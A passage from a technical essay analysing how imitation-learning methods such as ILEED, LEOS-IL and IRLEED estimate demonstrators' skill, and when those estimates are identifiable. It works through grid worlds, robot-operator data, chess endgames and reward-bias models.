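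The middle state determines the scale. Suppose an observer proposes a sharper best policy in the first state, with a probability of 0.85 for the first action. Demonstrator 1's level there would have to fall to 0.9, which corresponds to a score of 2.2. Their score in the last state is −1.8. The middle state's embedding is the sum of the other two, so their score in the middle state would be 0.4 and their level 0.6. Demonstrator 1 would then take the first action there about 13% of the time, but they never do so in the recordings.

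This argument works only if the embeddings are known. If the observer can also change the middle state's embedding from (1, 1) to (100, 100), demonstrator 1's score there rises to about 40 and their level returns to almost exactly 1. The sharper policy then fits the recordings as well as the true one.

ILEED has to learn the embeddings. It fits them to the recorded actions and can also train them to predict the embedding of the next state, so that states with similar next states tend to get similar embeddings. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that finding good embeddings can be hard when demonstrators leave some states unexplored. Pan and colleagues warn that estimates of expertise can be severely biased when demonstrators visit only partly overlapping or entirely separate states.

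### Tests in simulated grid worlds

The first experiments use four small grid worlds. In Empty, the program only has to reach a goal. In Lava and Obstacles, it must also avoid hazards, and in Unlock, it must fetch a key and open a door. Beliaev and colleagues created each demonstrator by mixing a trained policy with random actions, so the demonstrators' errors match the model's assumptions exactly. Each demonstrator's skill level is the same in every state.

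Each population had ten demonstrators. In the Obstacles world, when one demonstrator had an expertise of 0.99 and the other nine had 0.01, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, out of a maximum of about 1, and behavioural cloning earned 0.18. In Lava, both methods earned 0.95 with every population. In Unlock, ILEED was well ahead in two of the four populations and about level with behavioural cloning in a third, where expertise ranged evenly from 0.05 to 0.95.

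Some of ILEED's advantage over cloning cannot come from recognising skill. In Obstacles, ILEED earned 0.94 and cloning only 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were at 0.99 and so did not differ in skill. Noise in the demonstrations doesn't explain the gap either, because the trained policy earned 0.94 even with 10% random actions.

In a smaller test, Beliaev and colleagues measured the ranking directly by comparing two populations in Obstacles with the same average expertise. When expertise levels spanned 0.05–0.95, the ranking had no errors and the learned policy earned a reward of 0.86. Narrowing the range to 0.15–0.85 raised the ranking error to 0.27 and lowered the reward to 0.73. The method can thus misrank demonstrators whose levels are close, even when they make errors in the way the model assumes.

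ILEED can also miss the best fit, because it starts from random values and can get stuck on a poor solution. Beliaev and colleagues therefore ran it several times and kept the run with the highest likelihood. They repeated this in 100 trials, each with 1,000 recorded actions from ten demonstrators.

| Grid world | Beats average demonstrator, 1 run | Beats average demonstrator, best of 20 | Beats best demonstrator, 1 run | Beats best demonstrator, best of 20 |
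|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 94% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Lava | 79% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| Obstacles | 37% | 84% | 11% | 29% |
| Unlock | 25% | 59% | 0% | 0% |

The likelihood is therefore a useful guide to which run to keep, and it requires no rewards. But restarts help only with the search, not with deciding between two explanations that fit equally well, such as levels of 0.8 and 0.4 versus levels of 1 and 0.5.

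Expertise varied between states in only one experiment. Beliaev and colleagues placed Unlock, Lava and Empty one after another and used three demonstrators, each an expert in a different one. In the other two, each demonstrator followed the trained policy with a fixed probability and otherwise acted at random. When that probability was 1%, ILEED earned 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. Without the state embeddings it earned 0.19, and without the demonstrators' identities it earned 0.10, the same as cloning. When the probability was 50% or more, ILEED did slightly worse than the best demonstrator.

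This result shows that embeddings can help combine people's strengths, but the design guaranteed overlap. Demonstrators moved on to the next world even after failing the previous one, so all three appeared in every world. Real demonstrators who fail at an early step often never reach the later ones. Beliaev and colleagues say they have not yet compared estimated expertise with true expertise in tasks where expertise varies between states.

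### Six robot operators

The second set of experiments uses human data from the robomimic collection. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), six people controlled simulated robot arms with smartphones while watching a video stream. Two were experienced operators ("better"), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse"). For most tasks, each operator gave 50 demonstrations, 300 in total per task. According to the robomimic documentation, all 300 were successful, so success alone cannot distinguish the operators.

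Beliaev and colleagues used the square-nut task, as Xu and colleagues did. The better operators took 185 time steps on average, the okay operators 265 and the worse operators 357. The tiers also matter for training. Mandlekar and colleagues found that plain behavioural cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time when trained on demonstrations from the better pair of operators and 22.0% when trained on those from the worse pair.

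ILEED's strongest competitor was BC-RNN, a form of behavioural cloning with a memory of recent steps. Beliaev and colleagues added their model of expertise to the same kind of network. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Operators | BC-RNN | ILEED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
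| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 66.4 | 4.8 |

The gains are largest when both operators belong to the same tier and disappear when all three tiers are present, the opposite of what one would expect if they came from separating skilled from unskilled operators. Operators within a tier may still differ, and three runs per row leave a lot of uncertainty. But Beliaev and colleagues report no estimated levels for the six operators, so the experiment doesn't test whether ILEED ranked them correctly.

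The success rates are also optimistic for both methods. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy in the simulator throughout training and reported its best result, and Beliaev and colleagues did the same. Someone with only the recordings could not choose the best version this way. Choosing by prediction error on held-out data, or taking the final version, led to success rates at least 10% lower in relative terms.

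Overlap is harder to define here than in the grid worlds because the arm and the nut are almost never in exactly the same position twice. Which operators can be compared depends on which positions the neural network treats as similar.

### Chess endgames grouped by rating

The chess experiment is the only one in the paper that estimates the expertise of human players. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from about 10 million online games by players rated between 1000 and 2000. They sorted the players by rating into five equal groups and treated each group as one demonstrator. ILEED received neither the ratings nor the rules of chess.

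| Rating group | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated expertise | 0.9207 | 0.9274 | 0.9298 | 0.9328 | 0.9329 |

The estimates are in the right order, which would happen by chance once in 120 attempts, though those for the two strongest groups differ by only 0.0001. However, Beliaev and colleagues needed the ratings to form the groups. Pooling thousands of players of similar strength averages out personal habits and provides far more data than any single player could. The result therefore shows that the model can order groups someone has already sorted by skill, but not that it could rank unsorted individuals.

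The levels mean little on their own. A level of 0.93 doesn't indicate near-perfect play, because it is relative to the policy that ILEED learned, which lost an average of 3.27 pawns' worth of advantage per move according to a chess engine. Cloning lost 4.00 and random moves lost 12.30. If the program's list of actions included illegal moves, that could also help explain why all the levels are so high. Random choices would then often be illegal, while people's recorded moves never are, so the model would estimate that people rarely choose at random.

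The correct order in the table also does not show that weak players err at random. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the source of the chess data, presents a model that can be tuned to match human moves at a chosen level of skill, and extends the approach to predicting human errors. If errors were spread evenly over all the moves, they would be hard to predict. Stronger players may just be more consistent, which would be enough to produce this order.

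### Decisive but wrong

ILEED treats any departure from random choice as a step towards the best policy, so it rates decisive people as skilled. It cannot represent someone like Clara, who confidently makes the wrong move.

Suppose the first move in position C is right. Emma and another player like her each choose it 55% of the time, while Clara chooses the second move 88% of the time and each of the other moves 4% of the time. All three have played the position equally often. The model has to infer which move the best policy favours. If it infers the first, its skill estimates are 0.4 for Emma and the player like her, and 0 for Clara. If it infers the second, they are 0.84 for Clara and 0 for the other two.

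Maximum likelihood picks the explanation that most improves the total log-probability of the recorded moves over random guessing. Clara's moves improve the total by 0.89 if her favourite is right, while Emma's and her counterpart's improve it by only 0.20 each if theirs is. The model therefore ranks Clara first, although most players favour the right move. It would take five players like Emma to outweigh her.

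More data would not help, because these figures are already long-run frequencies. The players' departures from random choice are not proportional to each other, so an observer could tell that the model is wrong but not which player is right. If the model gave each person a single level, Clara's good play elsewhere would not help either, because it would raise her level and give her moves even more weight in the position she misunderstands.

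Simulated control tasks show a similar weakness. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested ILEED on landing a spacecraft, with three demonstrators at a time. ILEED's policy earned 1.06 times the best demonstrator's reward when the demonstrators pursued the correct reward noisily, but only 0.85 times when they pursued a distorted reward precisely. On the easier task of balancing a pole, it slightly outperformed the best demonstrator even with the distortion. Their later model adds a reward bias to account for such distortions. Pan and colleagues, who took poor behaviour from a half-trained policy instead of random choice, found that ILEED did about as badly as ordinary imitation.

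## When the form of poor behaviour is unknown

ILEED overrates someone like Clara because it has only one description of poor play, which is random choice. Pan and colleagues replace random choice with an unknown poor policy, which may be just as consistent as the good one. All demonstrators draw on the same good and poor behaviour and differ only in how much of each their recordings contain:

Pᵢ = αᵢP_good + (1 − αᵢ)P_poor.

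Pᵢ, the distribution of demonstrator i's state-action pairs, is a mixture of good and poor behaviour. The demonstrator's skill, αᵢ, is the share of those pairs that comes from good behaviour. The observer knows neither the distribution of good behaviour nor that of poor behaviour.

### A line with unknown ends

Suppose that drivers approaching a crossing brake early, midway or late. Good driving produces these actions in the proportions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and poor driving in the proportions (0, 0.4, 0.6). Farah's level is 0.8 and Greg's is 0.3, which gives these recordings:

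| | Early | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Greg | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

If we treat the three proportions as coordinates, every driver in the model is a point on the straight line from poor to good driving. Farah is four fifths of the way along it, and Greg is three tenths.

The observer sees only the drivers' points. Two of them determine the line, but its ends could be at the drivers' positions or anywhere further out, as long as no proportion becomes negative. All the accounts below predict exactly the same recordings.

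| Early braking in good driving | Early braking in poor driving | Farah's level | Greg's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 48% | 0% | 1 | 0.375 |
| 60% | 18% | 0.71 | 0 |
| 48% | 18% | 1 | 0 |
| 0% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In the second row, Farah is a perfect driver, and good driving includes some late braking. In the last row, good and poor driving are swapped, so Greg is the better driver. The ratio of their levels is not fixed either, because it changes with the form of poor behaviour. ILEED could determine ratios because that form was known.

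With three or more drivers, the line gives slightly more than a reversible order, because it also gives the ratios of the gaps between drivers. If Hana brakes early 30% of the time, midway 40% and late 30%, the gap between Farah and Hana is 1.5 times the gap between Hana and Greg, wherever the ends of the line are. The zero point, unit and direction of the scale remain unknown.

### Fixing the ends with anchor behaviours

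An observer who knows that only good drivers brake early and only poor drivers brake late can recover both levels. Early braking comes only from the good part, so its frequencies are proportional to α. Late braking comes only from the poor part, so its frequencies are proportional to 1 − α. This gives two equations:

α_Farah / α_Greg = 0.48 / 0.18 and (1 − α_Farah) / (1 − α_Greg) = 0.12 / 0.42.

Their only solution is 0.8 and 0.3.

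*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* proves the general result for two mixtures with both parts unknown. It assumes that neither part contains any share of the other, a condition called mutual irreducibility. For any two different mixtures, exactly one pair of parts satisfies this condition, apart from swapping the two labels. Because such a pair always exists, recordings of two demonstrators cannot show that the assumption is false.

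The solution places the ends as far apart as the data allow, so it gives the smallest possible difference in skill. For Farah and Greg that difference is 0.5, compared with 0.625 to 1 in the next three rows of the table. If Farah were perfect and sometimes braked late for good reason, the calculation would still put her at 0.8.

The paper deals with training labels that are sometimes wrong. To get the direction of the line, it separately assumes that the error rates of the two labels add up to less than 1. For the drivers, this means that Farah's share of poor behaviour plus Greg's share of good behaviour is below 1, which is equivalent to Farah being more skilled than Greg. The assumption is mild for labels, but making it for the drivers would mean assuming what the observer is trying to find out.

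Mutual irreducibility holds if each part has some behaviours that are arbitrarily rarer in it than in the other, even if neither part rules any behaviour out entirely. Two bell curves with different centres and equal spreads satisfy this. If their spreads differ, the condition fails because the wider curve can be written as a mixture that includes the narrower one. Poor movements by robot operators might well be more scattered than good ones, in which case the condition would fail for them too.

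Suppose good movements have a spread of 1 millimetre, while poor ones have a spread of 2 millimetres and are centred 1 millimetre away. About 42% of poor behaviour could then pass for good. The anchor calculation would estimate a level of 0.3 as 0.60 and a level of 0.8 as 0.88, which keeps their order but shrinks the gap between them by about two fifths. If the centres were 4 millimetres apart, about 3.5% of poor behaviour could pass for good, and the error would be small.

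Another way to find the poor end is to obtain a sample of poor behaviour. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) takes this sample from the program that is learning the task, because its early attempts are bad. The method treats the demonstrations as one unlabelled pool and steers the program towards those that do not resemble its own current behaviour. This works only if the poor demonstrations resemble the program's early mistakes. The method also does not use information about who produced each demonstration, so it does not estimate anyone's skill.

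### Using independence instead of anchors

*Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* finds the ends of the line from a different assumption, that two features of behaviour are unrelated within each part. Suppose good drivers signal 90% of the time and check their mirrors 90% of the time, while poor drivers do each 20% of the time. Within good driving, signalling says nothing about mirror checks, and the same is true within poor driving. In a mixture the two go together, because both are signs of good driving. Their covariance is

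α(1 − α) × 0.7²,

which is zero only when α is 0 or 1. The observer can therefore extend the line in both directions until the two features become unrelated. One such point is 1.4 times Farah's distribution minus 0.4 times Greg's, which is good driving. The other is 1.6 times Greg's minus 0.6 times Farah's, which is poor driving.

Unlike with anchors, the observer can check on fresh recordings whether the features are unrelated at these points. But passing the check does not prove that the points are the true parts or show which one is good. The assumption is also hard to satisfy with recorded behaviour. For example, signalling and mirror checks both depend on the traffic, so they would probably be related even among perfect drivers. The paper's experiments with real data use measurements of cells, not demonstrations.

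With a third unrelated feature, a single driver's recordings could be enough. *Identifying Finite Mixtures of Nonparametric Product Distributions and Causal Inference of Confounders* (2013) reports a proof by Hall and Zhou that three such features identify both parts of a two-part mixture and their proportions, whereas two features generally leave a continuum of solutions. The three features have the same role as the three people in the agreement formula, and they don't show which part is good either.

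### How LEOS-IL estimates skill

Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, estimates both parts and everyone's level at the same time. A neural network gives each state-action pair an optimality score f between 0 and 1, the probability that the pair came from good behaviour. The scores have no labels to train on, but the recordings show who produced each pair, so LEOS-IL converts the scores into predictions of who produced each pair and trains the network to improve them.

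The conversion comes from Lu, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*. They wanted to classify individuals using only unlabelled groups with known proportions, such as patients from regions with known rates of a disease. If every demonstrator supplies the same amount of data and f is calculated as if good and poor behaviour were equally common, the probability that demonstrator i produced a pair is proportional to

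αᵢf + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − f).

In the driving example, the correct scores are 1 for early braking, 0.5 for midway and 0 for late. With levels of 0.8 and 0.3, the formula attributes early braking to Farah with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%, midway braking with 50% and late braking with 22%. These figures match the recordings. For example, Farah accounts for 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.18) = 73% of all early braking.

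Lu and colleagues take the proportions as given, because nobody can learn them from unlabelled groups without further assumptions. LEOS-IL has to estimate them, so it starts with a random level between 0.1 and 0.9 for each demonstrator and trains the scores as if those levels were correct. It then resets each demonstrator's level to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5, and repeats the training and the reset.

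Pan and colleagues assume that the data contain anchor behaviours, because the levels would not be identifiable without them. The algorithm does not search for these behaviours. It counts pairs above and below 0.5, which treats every pair as belonging entirely to one part. This works only if good and poor behaviour hardly overlap. In the driving example, midway braking is equally common in both parts, so even perfect scores give the wrong levels. Counting it as poor gives levels of 0.48 for Farah and 0.18 for Greg, and counting it as good gives 0.88 and 0.58.

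Some random starts end with nearly equal levels for everyone. Pan and colleagues treat this as a failure and start again whenever the variance of the levels is below 0.0005. This assumes that skills differ by at least a certain amount. If six demonstrators had true levels evenly spread over a range of less than about 0.06, the rule would always reject the correct answer. The method therefore cannot conclude that a group is equally skilled.

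The conversion formula also stays the same when every α is replaced with 1 − α and every f with 1 − f, so training could learn either the correct direction or its reverse. The method therefore needs an expert to check some labels. If most of the checked labels are wrong, the method flips all the scores and levels.

### Results with six simulated demonstrators

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies that learn to walk, run or swim. They trained a program on each task with the true reward, saving an early version and the final one. On Ant, a four-legged walker, the early version earned a reward of about 1,270 and the final version about 6,770. They then built six demonstrators, each a set of 5,000 state-action pairs drawn from these two versions in a chosen proportion.

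When the true levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the average error was below 0.004 on all five tasks. When they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, it was between about 0.03 and 0.13. The table shows the low-skill estimates for three of the tasks, averaged over five runs.

| True level | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.158 | 0.177 |
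| Ant | 0.148 | 0.170 | 0.187 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Walker2d | 0.179 | 0.206 | 0.219 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.287 |

The estimates of skill are all too high, but they rank the demonstrators correctly on all five tasks and get the differences in skill about right. The ratios are wrong. On Ant, the best demonstrator has three times the skill of the worst, but the estimated ratio is only 1.7.

The classification results explain this pattern. On Ant, the method recognised almost all the good pairs but also labelled about 11% of the poor ones as good. If that share is the same for every demonstrator, a true level of α gives an estimate of about α + 0.11(1 − α). This is about 0.15 for the worst demonstrator and 0.24 for the best, close to the estimates in the table. Such an error raises the estimates without changing their order.

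The low-skill results depend heavily on the share of good behaviour that the method assumes when it calculates f. Pan and colleagues set this share to 0.5. On Ant, assuming 0.4 made the method label every pair as poor, and assuming 0.6 reduced its accuracy from 90% to 20%. With the wider range of skills, any value from 0.3 to 0.8 gave an accuracy above 99.9%. Adding demonstrators did not reliably reduce the error. In the low-skill test on Ant, the average error was 0.14 with two demonstrators, 0.06 with four, 0.10 with six and 0.02 with eight.

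These tests are built to satisfy the model's assumptions. All six demonstrators share the same good and poor behaviour, and the two versions of the program act so differently that a classifier can separate them almost perfectly when skills vary widely. The results show that the method can recover skill levels when its assumptions hold, but not how it would rank people, whose poor behaviour varies and often resembles good behaviour.

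LEOS-IL then uses the scores as rewards to train a new program. In the test with a wide range of skills, this program earned about 6,080 on Ant, compared with 1,430 for ILEED. But ILEED learned only from the recordings, whereas LEOS-IL also practised in the simulator, so these results don't directly compare their skill estimates.

The second stage also uses information that the recordings do not supply, namely the true average share of good data. During training, LEOS-IL repeatedly selects the highest-scoring pairs as examples of good behaviour, and Pan and colleagues set the fraction it selects to this true share. In the low-skill test on Ant, selecting the correct 10% led to a reward of about 5,930, while selecting 20% led to about 1,760. The method's estimates for these demonstrators average 20%, so someone who relied on them would have chosen the worse setting.

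### When differences in visited states look like skill

Unlike ILEED, this model does not need demonstrators to have acted in the same states. It compares whole distributions of state-action pairs, so it can also use differences between the states that skilled and less skilled people reach. For example, Anna's more frequent visits to position B would count in her favour.

Because the method isn't told what poor behaviour looks like, it can also treat any other difference in visited states as a difference in skill. Suppose Farah and Greg drive equally well, but Farah does 80% of her driving on motorways and Greg does 30% of his there. Each driver's recordings are an exact mixture of motorway and city driving, and every pair is an anchor because no motorway state occurs in a city. The method could therefore recover levels of 0.8 and 0.3 almost perfectly, although they measure where people drive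 rather than how well. An expert who checked the two labels would find good driving under both, but the only correction available would be to swap them.

Pan and colleagues also note that their mixture describes a collection of samples, not what happens when one person follows a mixed policy. Suppose a good chess player always makes a king move in position A, which leads to position B, and then plays the winning move. A poor player always pushes the pawn in A and so never reaches B, but would choose the drawing move there. Someone who plays half their games well and half badly fits the model, but someone who switches at random between good and poor play before every move will sometimes play the king move and then the drawing move. Their recordings then contain a state-action pair that neither good nor poor play ever produces, so their point is not on the line.

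### More than one kind of poor behaviour

The points also no longer lie on one line if people have different bad habits. Suppose Ivan never brakes late but sometimes swerves, which Farah and Greg never do. His good driving is like theirs, but when he drives poorly, he brakes midway 40% of the time and swerves 60% of the time. If 60% of his behaviour is good, he brakes early 36% of the time, brakes midway 40% of the time and swerves 24% of the time. No point on the line through Farah and Greg includes swerving, so an observer can tell that two parts are not enough to describe all three drivers. With only two drivers, the observer could not make this check, because any two points lie on a line.

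The drivers now lie in a triangle whose corners are good driving, late braking and swerving. For such cases, *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) requires at least as many different mixtures as parts, so three kinds of behaviour need at least three demonstrators. It also requires a stronger form of irreducibility, in which no blend of some parts contains any share of a blend of the others.

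The observer doesn't know which corner is good even if they find all three, and the possible rankings now include more than an order and its reverse.

| Corner taken as good | Farah | Greg | Ivan | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early braking | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Farah, Ivan, Greg |
| Mostly late braking | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | Greg, Farah, Ivan |
| Mostly swerving | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Ivan, then Farah and Greg tied |

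A method that assumes two parts can fail without any sign of it. Suppose that exactly half of everyone's driving is good, but drivers split the other half differently between the two bad habits. Their points again form a perfect line, with late brakers at one end and swervers at the other. LEOS-IL could fit these data well and still assign a wide range of levels to equally skilled drivers, because the levels would measure which mistakes they make.

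### Hidden actions and the same algebra

Differences between demonstrators can reveal more than skill. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) considers recordings that show who acted and what happened next, but not which action they took. In the paper's example, a television changes channel in a video. With one viewer, nobody can tell whether the viewer used a remote control or the set is faulty. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect the set only through their actions, the difference must come from what they do.

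For a given observation o, the distribution of the next observation o′ for demonstrator e is

P(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ P(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o).

This is again a mixture, in which the parts are the effects of the hidden actions and the proportions are the demonstrator's policy. Schur proves that the effects and the policies are identifiable, up to a relabelling of the actions, if the observer knows the number of actions, the actions' effects are distinct enough, and the demonstrators' policies are varied enough. If the effects change continuously across a connected range of observations, the same relabelling applies everywhere, and a few labelled actions are enough to determine it. The paper contains no experiments.

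The requirement for variety is strong because it implies that, for each action in each situation, at least one demonstrator never takes that action. If there are only two actions, one demonstrator must always take the first and another must always take the second.

Schur's method also chooses among the possible solutions in the opposite way to the anchor assumption, by picking the parts that are closest together while still explaining the data. For Farah and Greg, it would place the ends of the line at the drivers themselves, giving them levels of 1 and 0 instead of the 0.8 and 0.3 that anchors give. Both rules fit the recordings exactly. Schur's rule is correct if the group includes a completely good and a completely poor driver, and the anchor rule is correct if each kind of driving has a behaviour of its own.

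## Shared goals and the estimation of rewards

A mixture of good and poor behaviour cannot separate where Farah and Greg drive from how well they drive, because it contains no goal by which to judge their driving. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the goal first, as a reward, and an observer can then rank people by how much of that reward they earn. Because demonstrators make mistakes, most methods assume noisy choice, the exponential model introduced earlier with the example of Clara. In longer tasks, it makes the probability of an action proportional to

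exp(β × value).

The value of an action includes the rewards likely to follow it. People with a β of 0 choose at random, and the higher their β, the more consistently people choose the best action.

In ILEED's model, all mistakes are equally likely. Under noisy choice, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, so the frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward it loses. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, similarly prove that when people compare pairs of recorded runs, noisy comparisons reveal how much better one run is, while perfect comparisons reveal only which is better. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

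### Precision and stakes

Anna's recordings determine only the product of precision and reward, because the log-odds of choosing one action over another equal her precision, β, times the difference in value. Her precision of 2.2 assumed that the king move is worth 1 point more than the pawn push. If it is worth 10 points more, her precision is only 0.22, and she is a careless player in a high-stakes game. If it is worth 0.1 points more, her precision is 22, and she is a very careful player with little at stake. Longer tasks have the same ambiguity, because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing precision by ten leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

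In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) analyse this ambiguity in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They remove it by assuming that the vector of reward weights has a known length. Both precision and reward are then identifiable if the game's features vary enough and the players do not choose uniformly at random. If the assumed length is a fifth of the true one, the estimated rewards are too small by a factor of five and the estimated precision is too high by the same factor, but the relative importance of the features is still correct.

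Researchers who study consumer choice encountered the problem much earlier. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, point out that the unit of the utility scale in a standard choice model is inversely related to the variance of people's errors. Two groups with identical tastes can therefore have different estimated weights because one group chooses more randomly. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* uses ten datasets to compare models in which people differ in this randomness with models in which they differ in taste. But a model that lets every weight vary freely between people can already represent a difference in randomness, so a better fit does not show whether randomness or taste is responsible.

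A common remedy is to fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers how much weight a person gives to each of several rewards, requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Someone whose choices reveal the products (2, 1) then has weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a precision of 3. Applying the convention to each person separately assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Someone with products of (4, 2) would appear twice as precise, but they might instead care twice as much.

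Many methods instead set β to 1 for everyone. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it in simulated navigation tasks. The model gives a probability of at most e^−β to choosing an option worth 1 point less than the best, which is 37% for a β of 1 and 0.7% for a β of 5. A method that assumes a β of 5 therefore treats an ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the true reward.

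Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by asking people to pursue rewards that the researchers already know. With four such rewards and five responses to each, the rewards learned using the estimated β were about as good as those learned using the true β. The method determines the scale only because someone supplies a known goal, which unlabelled demonstrations lack.

### What a shared reward adds

Suppose Julia and Karl are drivers who share a reward with two features, time saved and safety margin. Let θ be the list of weights that the reward gives to these features. Each driver's choices reveal the product

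uᵢ = βᵢθ.

When two options differ only in that one saves one more unit of time, Julia chooses that option in 88% of cases and Karl in 73%. When they differ only in that one has one more unit of safety margin, the figures are 73% and 62%. The log-odds give u = (2, 1) for Julia and (1, 0.5) for Karl.

Julia's numbers are twice Karl's, so her precision is twice his. The reward might be (2, 1), with precisions of 1 and 0.5, or (4, 2), with precisions of 0.5 and 0.25, but the ratio of their precisions is always 2. Precision is therefore identifiable up to a common scale. As with ILEED, the order cannot be reversed, because β cannot be negative.

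Under this model, the more precise driver is also the more skilled. People who choose noisily behave as if maximising their reward plus 1/β times a measure of how varied their actions are. A higher β gives variety less weight, so the reward they earn in a given environment rises or stays the same.

Unlike ILEED, this method can compare people who have never been in the same state. If Julia drives only in the city and Karl only on motorways, their choices about time still give 2 for Julia and 1 for Karl. But each feature must have the same weight everywhere, and the drivers must share at least one feature that matters to the reward. If Julia's choices revealed only her weight on time and Karl's only his weight on safety, we could not compare their precisions.

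The recordings can also rule out a shared reward. A third driver with products of (1, 2) could not share a reward with Julia and Karl, because no precision turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). At least one of the three must have a different aim or a biased view of the reward, but the recordings do not show which.

### Individual reward biases

Clara, the chess player who confidently chooses the wrong move, has a high precision and a large reward bias. Adding such a bias εᵢ for each person gives

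uᵢ = βᵢ(θ + εᵢ).

This one addition removes everything that the shared reward had made identifiable. For any θ and any positive precisions, setting εᵢ = uᵢ/βᵢ − θ reproduces everyone's choices exactly. Julia and Karl's recordings fit both of the following accounts:

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward θ | (2, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Julia's precision | 1 | 1 |
| Julia's bias | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
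| Karl's precision | 0.5 | 5 |
| Karl's bias | (0, 0) | (1.2, −2.9) |

In the second account, saving time is bad and Karl is five times as precise as Julia. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for people who compare options without paying full attention. If each comparison can have its own default answer, any reward and any non-negative levels of attention fit the data. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model would resolve this ambiguity.

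Mistaken beliefs make the problem larger still. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts the unknowns when the observer knows neither how a person discounts the future nor what they expect each action to do. A task with 100 states and four actions has 40,301 unknown numbers but only 300 independent choice probabilities.

Preferring small biases does not solve the problem by itself. Multiplying every precision by 100 and dividing θ and all the biases by 100 leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the biases can be made arbitrarily small. Even with the scale of θ fixed, an observer would still need a reason to think the smallest biases are the true ones.

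A stronger assumption is that biases average zero across people, and that each person's bias is independent of other people's and of their own precision. The average of uᵢ over many demonstrators then approaches the average precision times θ. This gives the direction of θ, meaning the relative weights of the features, but not its size. The direction is enough to rank people, because multiplying it by the average features in someone's recordings gives their total reward up to a positive factor that is the same for everyone.

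For example, let θ be (2, 1) and let four drivers with a precision of 1 have biases of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their products are (3, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 0), which average (2, 1). But if the driver who overvalues time were twice as precise as the others, the average would be (2.75, 1.25). Time would then appear 2.2 times as important as safety instead of twice.

The accuracy of this average depends on the number of demonstrators and how much data each provides. If everyone has a precision of 1 and each weight's bias has a standard deviation of 1, the average of three people has a standard error of 0.58 per weight, however long their recordings are. With 100 people, it is 0.1. A bias that everyone shares never averages out, which is also why a club's common habit looks like good play.

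### IRLEED

Beliaev and Pedarsani use the model with individual biases in IRLEED, which they developed after ILEED. They point out that standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats everyone as a single expert, matches the group's average behaviour and so earns only the average demonstrator's reward. IRLEED searches for the shared reward, and each demonstrator's bias and precision, that together make the recordings most probable.

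The method repeatedly compares the features in each person's recordings with those that its current estimates predict, and makes three kinds of adjustment:

- Each bias changes to reduce the mismatch for that person.
- The shared reward changes to reduce everyone's mismatches together, with more weight on people whose estimated precision is higher.
- A person's precision falls if the predicted behaviour earns more than the recorded behaviour under the reward that the person seems to pursue, and rises if it earns less.

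The adjustment to the shared reward is the sum of the adjustments to the biases. Once the biases account for everyone's behaviour, all these adjustments are zero, whatever the shared reward is. Beliaev and Pedarsani accordingly state that the true reward is not the unique solution and that they cannot guarantee recovering it.

The training procedure therefore influences which solution the method finds. In their first experiment, Beliaev and Pedarsani let the shared reward settle before they adjusted the biases and precisions, and did this twice. The shared reward explains as much as it can before the biases account for the rest. This favours a consensus, which is sensible if biases cancel out.

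In the grid-world experiment, the demonstrators' biases cancelled out on average because they were drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. Each simulated group had five demonstrators. Across 121 combinations of precision and bias, IRLEED improved on standard inverse reinforcement learning by 30.3%, and its advantage grew with larger biases and higher precision. In one example, the demonstrators visited a corner too often, which led the standard method to give that corner too much reward. IRLEED largely avoided this error.

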